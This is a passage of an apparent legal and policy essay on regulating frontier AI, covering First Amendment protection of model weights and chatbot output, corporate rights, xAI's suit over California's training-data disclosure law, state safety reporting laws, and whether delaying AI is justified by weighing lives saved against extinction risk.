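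Unlike a CD, which plays the song the musician recorded, a model produces text that its developer never chose or saw. A social media company also shows users the posts it selects, whereas a developer normally doesn't show users its training data. The comparison with curation is therefore strongest against a law that controls which writings a developer may train on. It is weaker against a law that limits models able to help someone build a biological weapon, since that law would treat the Fox News model and the MSNBC model alike.

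Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. Paradis takes almost the opposite view, applying only intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on algorithms and reserving strict scrutiny for restrictions on the model itself. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they believe the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. But the panel left that question open, and the Second Circuit later treated object code as speech between programmers, so the comparison does little to settle whether weights are protected.

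### Whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, blaming his conversations with the company's chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving open whether the output was speech.

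Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think that chatbot output is generally not protected human expression, because it doesn't pass on a message from one person to another. Developers build chatbots to be able to say almost anything, including things that neither the developer nor the user knows or believes. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing about, and it can call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at the company prefers John.

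Atkinson and colleagues argue that a model's output isn't speech because the model has no intention to communicate, and that users therefore have little or no right to receive it. They make an exception when a developer directs a model to produce a particular message.

Even if a chatbot's output has no speaker, it may have listeners with First Amendment interests. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing to deliver foreign communist propaganda. As Mark and Scher note, the First Amendment can protect such material for the sake of the people who want to read it. A reader can learn from a chatbot's explanation of tax law whether or not anyone meant to say it. The user may also be a speaker. Someone who asks a model to improve a letter to the editor and then sends it is speaking just as much as someone who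 hires a ghostwriter.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government, and they would give tools for expression some protection, though less than speech itself. So they disagree with people who favor protecting AI outputs mostly about how strongly the government must justify a safety rule.

Outputs that command other software, as when an AI agent moves money or changes a file, have a much weaker claim to First Amendment coverage. The Second Circuit denied coverage to a trading program that told its users when to buy and sell, because they were supposed to obey it without using their own judgment. An agent that sends commands directly to a bank's computers leaves even less room for human judgment.

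### What a release rule would have to survive

If the First Amendment doesn't cover the release of weights, a restriction normally faces only rational-basis review, and the government nearly always wins. If it does cover the release, the result depends on what the government restricts and why.

A rule aimed at what a model can do would probably get intermediate scrutiny, as the DVD law did. This is essentially the draft-card test that Ram adapted for research, except that it asks whether the government is trying to suppress expression rather than knowledge. The rule does not have to be the least restrictive one possible, but Atkinson and colleagues point out that the government must show that the harm is real and not merely conjectural. Montana's demand that restrictions be "demonstrably necessary" raises the same difficulty.

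California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been a good test. It would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as helping someone create a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to take precautions against such misuse. Developers probably couldn't have maintained those precautions after publishing a model's weights, so the bill would have stopped some releases. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein disagree about whether it was good policy, but they all think it was constitutional. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They think the state would have lost in court if it had rejected every developer's certificate without reading it.

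A rule aimed at what a model says would face strict scrutiny, the standard that Montana adopted for restrictions on computing. A ban on models that praise a political party would obviously fail, and so would one on models that question the safety of vaccines. (Laws that make developers disclose information raise a separate question about compelled speech.)

Some safety rules are hard to put in either category. For example, a law might forbid releasing any model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon. The legislature would care about what people could do with the model, but officials would enforce the law by asking the model questions and reading its answers, so a developer could reasonably call it a rule about content. The law might well survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass death is as compelling as any interest and the ban would leave people free to discuss biology.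 Even Paradis thinks there is legal support for stopping AI systems from explaining how to commit serious crimes, and notes that laws challenged on national security grounds have sometimes survived strict scrutiny.

Licensing also raises the doctrine of *prior restraint*. A prior restraint is an official act that forbids expression before it happens, instead of punishing it afterward, and courts presume such acts unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. If the government classified AI research and forbade its publication, that would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The judge who blocked the hydrogen bomb article in 1979 thought the government had met a similar test, but governments rarely do.

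Mark and Scher call a licensing system for releasing models an *administrative* prior restraint, and think courts would probably allow one with proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and courts to review their decisions promptly. The export rules in *Bernstein* failed partly because they lacked such safeguards and gave officials almost unlimited discretion. *Is Code Protected Speech?* describes the same objection to licensing 3D-printed gun files. A law would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if it told an agency which dangerous abilities to test for, set a deadline and gave developers a quick appeal than if it let officials block any release they thought unwise.

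The deadline could cause trouble because evaluators may need months to find out what a new model can do, whereas a censor can watch a film in two hours. If the law treats an expired deadline as permission, a developer could publish the weights before the tests were finished, and the government couldn't get them back. A court concerned about this might accept a longer deadline for models than for films, particularly if the developer could publish its research and sell supervised access in the meantime.

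## Whether companies and research institutions hold these rights

Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger went to court as individuals over programs they wanted to share. But the most capable AI models come from companies, and a company that says a government is violating its freedom of speech or enterprise has to explain how it can have those freedoms.

A company can have a liberty in Hohfeld's sense, because there are many things it has no duty to avoid doing. It is harder to explain how a company could have moral claims against interference, because a claim has to belong to someone whom the interference would wrong. If a government wrongs anyone by stopping a lone researcher's experiment, it wrongs the researcher. If it stops OpenAI's training run, the wronged party could be OpenAI itself, its shareholders, its staff or its users.

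### Autonomy and usefulness

In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguishes autonomy rights from utility rights. An autonomy right protects people's choices out of respect for those people, so it can hold even when society would be better off overriding it. A utility right exists because of the good it does. Dan-Cohen thinks organizations can have utility rights of their own, but can invoke autonomy rights only on behalf of individuals.

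He imagines a company that buys back all its shares, so that it has no owners, and then replaces its managers and workers with computers. We might have good reasons to let this company keep trading, because customers like its products, but it is hard to believe that closing it would disrespect anybody. An AI company that handed all its work to its own models would likewise have no human managers or workers, though it would still have owners.

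Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), take companies more seriously as agents. Suppose three directors agree to delay a model's release only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak. One believes both, one believes only that the model is dangerous, and one believes only that the safeguards are weak. Most directors think the model is dangerous, and most think the safeguards are weak, yet most oppose a delay. To be consistent, the board has to adopt at least one view that a majority of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have judgments of its own and can be responsible for acting on them. But they don't think this gives a company the same rights as a person. They think its rights should depend on the interests of the individuals whom those rights would affect.

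The philosopher Peter French went further in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), arguing that a company's decision procedures give it intentions of its own, and that it can therefore have the rights and duties we normally give to moral persons. His argument explains how we can blame a company when no single employee is at fault. It is less convincing about rights, because being able to act on reasons doesn't show that a company has a welfare or a conscience that a government ought to respect.

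On another view, a company has rights because its members exercise theirs through it. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), when it let a family-owned chain of craft stores refuse on religious grounds to pay for certain contraceptives. The majority said that protecting the company's religious freedom protected the people who owned and controlled it. This is plausible for a family business whose owners agree, but less so for a large AI company, many of whose investors own shares through pension funds and may not know it.

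The vehicle view is right that people keep their rights when they work together, but working together doesn't give them new ones. If none of a laboratory's engineers may endanger the neighbors, incorporating doesn't give them permission to do so.

### Whose interests a company's right serves

These theories matter most when a company's right conflicts with safety. A person's right to autonomy can protect choices that are bad for that person, so a climber may attempt a mountain where one climber in ten dies. A company can't make the same argument if its right exists for its users' benefit. If a release exposes those users to a 1% chance of death, their interests, which supported the company's right, also count against the release. The company would have to show that its users gain more than they risk, or that they have accepted the danger.

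A right held for members' sake has a similar limit. A laboratory's founders may have chosen to risk their own lives, but its cleaners and the people whose pensions are invested in it probably haven't. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill are neither members nor users, so any right the company holds for those groups still has to be weighed against outsiders' claims.

French's view would give the company a right that doesn't depend on anyone else's interests. That right could help the company challenge a pointless license fee, but it would help much less against a safety rule, because even human beings have no general right to endanger others.

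### Corporate speech in American courts

American courts mostly avoid saying what a company is. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), two banks and three other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax in Massachusetts, but a state criminal statute prohibited it. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies, five to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the Court should ask whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether companies have the same speech rights as people, because voters can learn from an argument about taxes whoever makes it.

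The argument for corporate speech rights rests largely on the rights of listeners. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that corporate speech isn't individual self-expression, and that shareholders shouldn't have to fund political views they reject. Justice William Rehnquist thought a state that creates companies for business need not also give them political liberties.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) concerned a nonprofit that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton. The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a ban on companies' independent spending on elections. Justice Anthony Kennedy relied on voters' need for information, but he also described companies as associations of citizens, which is closer to the vehicle view. Eight of the nine justices also upheld rules that made the nonprofit identify itself in its advertisements and disclose who paid for them. If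 companies may speak because the public benefits from information, the same reasoning supports these disclosure rules.

AI companies already invoke the First Amendment, as Anthropic did in its 2026 suit against the Department of War. But companies don't have every constitutional right. Since 1906 the Supreme Court has refused them the privilege against self-incrimination, so a company can't withhold incriminating records as a person sometimes can.

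### Companies under European law

Article 19(3) of Germany's Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic legal persons "to the extent that the nature of such rights permits". A company can therefore claim the right to own property or run a business, but not the right to human dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court has justified this extension by pointing to the people behind the organization, much as List and Pettit would. In 2011 the court extended the provision to companies from elsewhere in the EU. An American AI company can't invoke most of these rights directly, though a German subsidiary could.

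A company's rights can affect who pays for safety even when they don't prevent a ban. After the Fukushima accident, Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, and several energy companies complained that this violated their property rights. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit but required compensation for some of their losses.

The European Convention on Human Rights expressly protects the property of legal persons, and companies can bring cases under other articles too. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company selling satellite dishes wanted to demonstrate one at a trade fair by showing a Soviet television program. The Swiss authorities refused permission because the Soviet Union hadn't consented. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of expression, even though the company's interest was commercial. But the court has given governments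 more latitude to restrict commercial speech than political speech, so a company's right may provide rather weak protection.

### Universities and their researchers

A university's freedom can conflict with that of its own staff. *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957) arose after the state's attorney general questioned a Marxist economist about a university lecture. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed that the state had gone too far and endorsed a university's freedom to decide who may teach, what and how they teach, and who may study there. That freedom protects a university from politicians, but administrators can also cite it to overrule a professor.

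In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), Virginia professors challenged a law that required state employees to get permission before viewing sexually explicit material on state computers. The Fourth Circuit held that any special constitutional right of academic freedom belongs to the university, not to individual professors. In Germany, by contrast, the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1973 that professors must keep a decisive say over research within a university's governing bodies, so a scientist can invoke freedom of research against the institution as well as the state.

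The German approach fits the reasons for scientific freedom better, since an institution that can silence its researchers can hide mistakes as effectively as a government can. The same conflict arises when an engineer at an AI company wants to publish a worrying result and the company objects. Neither American theory helps the engineer, because the First Amendment doesn't bind private employers. Legislatures can help, as California did with SB 53, which protects some employees of AI companies who report serious dangers.

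### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law has applied since January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022 that are available to Californians, including free ones. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, the kinds of data they contain, how they serve the system's purpose, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Some systems used for security, aviation or national defense are exempt. The law sets no penalty of its own, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies the state's unfair competition law as a likely means of enforcement.

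Elon Musk's xAI sued on December 29, 2025 and posted a brief disclosure the next day. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to suspend enforcement against the company for three reasons:

- *Property.* Information about datasets is a trade secret, valuable because rivals don't have it, and the state would destroy that value without paying.
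- *Speech.* The freedom to speak includes the freedom not to, even about facts. The law also favors some viewpoints, because it exempts certain purposes and aims to expose bias in training data.
- *Vagueness.* The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

The property argument has some support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company's research data could be property. The government's disclosure of the data could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality when the company submitted it, but not if the company had been warned that the data might be disclosed. xAI says it began developing its secrets in early 2023, about a year before legislators introduced AB 2013. That would make its claim stronger for older models than for newer ones.

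Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI could sue, but found its trade secret claim too abstract. xAI had explained why an AI company's datasets might be unusual without saying what was unusual about its own. It also used the word "dataset" freely in its complaint, which weakened its argument that the word was vague. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If the state accepts those, xAI will have trouble showing that compliance requires it to reveal anything valuable.

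xAI came closer on speech. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, and he didn't believe that no consumer could make use of them. He found nothing about bias in the statute, and traced the language xAI cited to one of the bill's supporters. But he couldn't yet tell whether the law demanded more disclosure than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

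xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argued there, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had asserted and was not enough to justify the law. Three judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, which is a fair question about a law whose list of 12 topics is not exhaustive. The court had not ruled by the end of November, and the law remains in force.

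### How much a company can be made to say

The answer depends largely on which test the judges choose. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone says, and few laws survive it. Commercial speech normally gets intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal applied. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), lets a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they reasonably serve a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome.

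Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts from them. This is Dan-Cohen's point applied to disclosure. Unlike a schoolchild who refuses to salute the flag as a matter of conscience, as in an earlier Supreme Court case, a company that declines to list its data sources is usually protecting only a competitive advantage.

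A brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. Parents may want to know whether a chatbot's training data included child sexual abuse material, and artists whether the developer paid for their work. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, which argues for less strict review of laws that give the public accurate information about products.

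xAI's better reply is that listeners' interests have no obvious stopping point. Consumers might like to know almost anything about a company, and a state could use its demands to put pressure on companies whose opinions it dislikes. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found a California law likely unconstitutional because it made social media companies report how they defined and handled topics such as hate speech and disinformation. Employees would have had to write those reports, and they do have consciences, so even someone who thinks companies have only borrowed rights can object to compelled opinions.

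The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on November 9, 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal. *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* concerned two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a divided panel allowed the state to make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The panel held that the state probably could not make them report emissions from suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. The court objected that those assessments required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

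This should help California defend AB 2013, which requires companies to disclose facts about their own products. xAI can respond that explaining how data serves a system's "intended purpose" takes some judgment, though little of that judgment is political.

### The safety disclosure laws

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could threaten three state AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect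 at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

A ruling on trade secrets would probably threaten these laws less than a ruling on speech. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. Developers also now know about the duties before they train their next models, which weakens any claim that they expected secrecy.

If the courts follow *Sanchez*, the duties to report facts look fairly safe. Whether an incident happened is a question of fact, and the developer usually knows more about it than anyone else. Reporting it to a state agency also differs from making a public statement. Bernal considered that distinction before treating AB 2013 as a public disclosure rule. A duty to publish an existing safety policy should also be defensible, since the *X Corp.* judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose existing content policies.

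The risk assessments are more vulnerable. A developer must judge how likely its model is to contribute to a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree about this at least as much as about a company's climate risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger. They also suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful. The safety disclosures most useful to people at risk may therefore be the hardest to defend.

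California could reply that SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions, so a company that tests a model and finds no serious danger can say so. The state also has a stronger interest here than in *Sanchez*, because information about catastrophic risk may help save lives, whereas the climate assessments were mainly for investors. That interest could justify the requirements even under strict scrutiny, if the state asks for no more than it needs. Legislators could make the laws easier to defend in court by requiring companies to publish their tests, results and thresholds, and to send more speculative forecasts to regulators in confidence.

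xAI's own motion helps the states a little. It complains that AB 2013 does not warn the public about dangers, and says that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test how well models work are "far more useful to consumers than raw data". SB 53 asks developers for something like the first kind of report, and Illinois will require audits by outsiders. xAI could consistently say that it prefers to publish such reports voluntarily, but it would have difficulty arguing that they are useless.

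Companies that want less regulation might regret winning this argument. The climate assessments failed in *Sanchez* partly because California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI safety, a state that can't make developers describe their risks may decide to limit what they build.

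## The right to benefit from scientific progress as a claim against delay

A company that can't defeat a safety rule by appealing to its own rights may appeal to other people's. Suppose a rule delays a model by a year, and the model would have helped find a cure for pancreatic cancer. Patients who die during that year lose far more than the company does, and patients can clearly hold rights. International law recognizes a right to benefit from scientific progress, which seems to fit their case.

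### The text and its drafting

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". René Cassin, the French delegate, argued during the drafting that people who could not play an equal part in scientific progress should still be able to enjoy its benefits. The Soviet Union wanted to add that science must serve progress and international peace. Other delegations voted this down, partly because they feared it would help governments control research.

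Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is a treaty. Article 15 recognizes everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" and requires states to develop and spread science and to respect researchers' freedom.

Individuals hold this right, and states owe the duties it creates. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not bound. Canada, China and nearly all of Europe are bound, but even there the right has had little effect. According to Treatment Action Group (2020), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, scholars have called it "the forgotten human right".

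### What the UN committee requires

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, explained its interpretation of the right in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The Global Campus of Human Rights points out that the committee adopted it five days before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. The comment does not bind states. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that its influence depends on whether people regard its interpretation as legitimate.

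Much of the document helps patients. The committee holds that science must be *available*, meaning that progress is taking place and that states direct resources toward it. States must use as much of their resources as they can to give everyone the best available medical applications of science. When they fund research, they must give priority to the areas of greatest need. The committee also presumes that states may not take backward steps, such as abolishing programs that science depends on.

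States may limit the right to benefit from scientific progress by law to promote the general welfare, if they use the least restrictive effective means. They can restrict products to keep people safe, but they face a strict burden of justification if they restrict the content of research.

The committee also endorses a version of the precautionary principle. If an activity may cause unacceptable harm, states should act to avoid or reduce that harm without waiting for full scientific certainty. Harm is unacceptable if, for example, it threatens human life or health, or if it is serious and effectively irreversible, and an AI catastrophe would meet both criteria. But the committee adds that precaution should not prevent beneficial scientific progress, and that in controversial cases the public should learn about the risks and decide whether to accept them.

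Most of the document's remarks on AI concern less extreme problems. The committee expected AI to raise productivity, and it worried about unemployment and discriminatory algorithms. It wanted the law to make large technology companies check whether their activities harm human rights. It also listed AI-based autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons among the gravest technological risks, and called for international agreements to prevent or reduce such risks.

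UN officials have since expressed broader fears. In July 2026, UN experts warned that the chance to control AI was slipping away (Euronews, *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality*, 2026). In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, complained to the Human Rights Council that a few men had nearly unchecked control of the technology. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Türk wanted governments to agree on limits because of a possible existential risk.

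### The patients' case

About 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease. In the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thought this progress might eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan. If he is even partly right, a year's delay could lead to millions more deaths.

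The patients' claim resembles the public's claim against catastrophe because nobody can compensate the dead in either case. Someone with six months to live could lose everything if progress is delayed by a year, while a healthy 20-year-old would probably lose very little. Bostrom adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

AIDS patients and their supporters won a similar argument with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. In 1988 they protested at its headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental treatments, and the agency sped up. But in 1994 Treatment Action Group, which grew out of that movement, asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a new HIV drug before approving it, because fast approvals were leaving patients unsure which drugs worked. The 1988 activists were also asking to take risks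 with their own lives, whereas a patient who wants a dangerous AI system built sooner is asking other people to share the risk.

Amodei's essay is a forecast, but researchers have begun to measure medical benefits. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very difficult cases, while general physicians with reference materials did so in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

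That is a large difference, but a correct diagnosis helps only if the patient can get a treatment that works. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show how real patients would fare, and that a hospital study is planned.

### A break-even sum

Suppose AI would prevent a fraction *f* of the world's deaths each year, and a one-year delay would lose one year of that benefit. The delay then costs 60 million × *f* lives. If it also lowers the chance of human extinction, it saves that reduction multiplied by the world's 8.2 billion people. The two are equal when

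reduction in extinction risk = (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion) × *f* ≈ 0.73% × *f*

| Share of deaths AI would prevent (*f*) | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Matching cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 10% | 6 million | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 50% | 30 million | about 1 in 270 |
| 100% | 60 million | about 1 in 140 |

In the earlier case, a one-year delay that removed the whole 1% risk would pass this test for any value of *f*. If the delay removed only a tenth of that risk, it would pass only if *f* were below about 14%.

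Better diagnosis gives some idea of what a modest *f* might be. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that misdiagnosis kills about 371,000 Americans a year. If AI prevented a quarter of those deaths, that would be about 3% of all American deaths. If the same share held worldwide, a year's delay would lead to 1.8 million more deaths. Cutting extinction risk by about 1 in 4,600 would save as many lives on average.

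But Microsoft's system already exists, and hospitals could still use it under a rule that delayed only larger and more dangerous models. The delay would hold back only whatever benefit those models could add. Supporters of speed need evidence about that benefit, and the study does not provide it.

The sum makes several assumptions, and they don't all favor the same side.

*The benefit can arrive gradually.* Amodei expects clinical trials to slow things down, so AI might prevent few deaths at first. Slow trials would do little to reduce the deaths caused by delay, though. Suppose AI prevents 5% of deaths in its first year, 10% in its second, 15% in its third and 20% in every later year. A one-year delay loses five percentage points in each of the first four years, or 20% of one year's deaths in total. So *f* should be the share of deaths that AI eventually prevents.

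The break-even figure counts every death equally, but many people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If preventing a death today adds 10 years of life, counting years instead of lives reduces the figure to about 0.18% × *f*. But if superintelligence made old people young again, as Bostrom supposes, people who died during the delay would lose as much as people the AI killed, and the original figure would be about right.

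Bostrom counts only people now alive in this paper. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to that loss will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. In a note introducing the paper, Bostrom says that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall.

Safety justifies a delay only if the delay reduces the risk, and Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could fail to do this. For example, research might move to less scrupulous developers, or better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt afterward. A delay that fails in this way causes deaths by postponing the benefits of research, without making anyone safer.

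### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Bostrom's own model estimates how long to wait. Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research is reducing that chance. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a successful launch and *m*₁ the rate after it. His solution implies that waiting is worthwhile only while

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

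Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at about 0.07%. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the world should launch as soon as the risk falls to about 19%.

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% seems too high, because it would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. He gets this rate by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left are equally likely to die in any year. Most people are unlikely to die soon and much more likely to die later, so his figure exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. With the actual rate of 0.73%, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6%. Faster safety research would lower it further.

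A fall in ordinary death rates would also mean fewer deaths while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that waiting as long as 50 years might make sense if effective anti-aging treatments were developed without it. Less dangerous AI systems might help find such treatments, so medical progress could become a reason to postpone superintelligence.

### Being left to die and being killed

Both calculations treat a death from cancer and a death caused by AI as equally bad. Many people who believe in rights would object that a claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to be saved.

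In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot gave an example that resembles the AI case. A hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. Foot thought the hospital may not make the gas, even though the five will die. If a claim not to be killed weighs ten times as much as a claim to be saved, the break-even figure falls to 0.073% × *f*. The number ten is arbitrary, but any extra weight makes delay easier to justify.

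Supporters of speed can reply that Foot's sixth patient is certain to die and gains nothing. Suppose instead that the fumes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching every room in the hospital, including those of the five, and that any patient might later need the gas. Many patients would then want the hospital to make the gas. AI resembles this second case if its benefits are widely shared. Whether developers can justify the risk to each person individually is a separate question.

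They can also reply that a government that delays AI interferes with help rather than just failing to provide it. An official who stops a lifeguard's boat on its way to a drowning swimmer has interfered with a rescue, and dying patients could make the same complaint about a regulator who blocks a cure.

But if the boat was about to run over several other swimmers, the official was protecting them, and the lifeguard had no right to take that route. Similarly, the patients' complaint about interference assumes that the developer was entitled to help them in this way, which depends on how dangerous the system is. A regulator who blocks the system because of a real and serious danger has not wronged the patients. But one who blocks it over a trivial or imaginary risk has wronged the patients who die as a result, even if nobody ever knows who they were.

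### A share of the benefits or a right to speed

Critics of the patients' argument can say that Article 15 only gives people a right to share in scientific advances that already exist. On this reading, it would forbid a government from reserving a new cancer drug for the rich, but it would not entitle anyone to have the drug invented by a particular date.

This reading is too narrow, because Article 15 expressly requires states to take steps to develop science. On the committee's account, a government that did nothing to promote medical research would breach the Covenant even if it gave everyone access to existing medicines. Patients therefore have some claim to have new benefits produced.

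The right to benefit from scientific progress doesn't imply a right to the fastest possible progress. The committee gives states wide discretion over how to fulfill the right and expects this to take time. If people had a right to maximum speed, a government would violate it whenever it built a road with money that could have paid for a laboratory. A patient can fairly demand that a government take the harm from delay seriously, but not that it permit a particular company's training run.

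A government can also help patients without allowing more dangerous AI. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, though existing drugs can usually cure it. The committee says states must provide access to treatments that are critical to health and prevent unreasonable prices from putting essential medicines out of reach. A company that cites dying patients to oppose a safety rule should therefore expect questions about what it would charge them for treatment.

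The committee's presumption against going backward is more useful to patients when a rule removes something they already have. A government that ordered hospitals to stop using a working diagnostic system would need a strong justification. Delaying future models is harder to call a step backward, although it could become one if it ended research programs that medicine depends on.

### Protection from science's harms

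Article 15 mentions only the benefits of science, but Hubert's *A Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026) gives the right three core elements: participation in science, access to its benefits, and protection from its adverse effects. If this is correct, people who fear AI can invoke the same right as people who hope it will cure their illnesses.

Skeptics can object that the committee has read protection into a text that doesn't mention it. Its comment is not binding, and states never agreed to a general duty of precaution when they ratified the Covenant. But it would be strange if a right to enjoy the benefits of science required a government to permit something likely to kill the people who hold that right. The objection would also change little in practice, because the Covenant separately protects health and another UN treaty protects life, so a government could rely on those rights to restrict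 a dangerous system.

A right that includes protection can't by itself determine whether to delay AI, but it does affect how a government should decide. Hubert argues that states must inform people about important technologies and seek their views before wide deployment. By the time a technology is widely deployed, companies have usually settled what it is for and who will bear its risks. Residents who oppose a data center, for example, object very late in the process.

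Patients have as much reason as anyone to want this earlier say. Unless the government disclosed the danger of a promising medical model, they could not tell whether it had good grounds to delay the model, or what they would be risking for a cure if it approved the model. A developer that argues delay will lead to deaths should therefore publish its estimates of the deaths its system would prevent and the chance of catastrophe, with enough evidence for outsiders to check them.

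## Who must prove the danger, and how certain the proof must be

Experts may disagree about whether a system is dangerous even after its developer publishes its estimates and evidence. The decision then depends on who bears the *burden of proof*, and therefore loses if the evidence does not settle the question. People who prioritize liberty put the burden on the government, because they believe a free person needs no permission until somebody shows a good reason to interfere. People who prioritize precaution put it on the developer, who creates the danger and usually knows most about it.

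### Who loses when nobody knows

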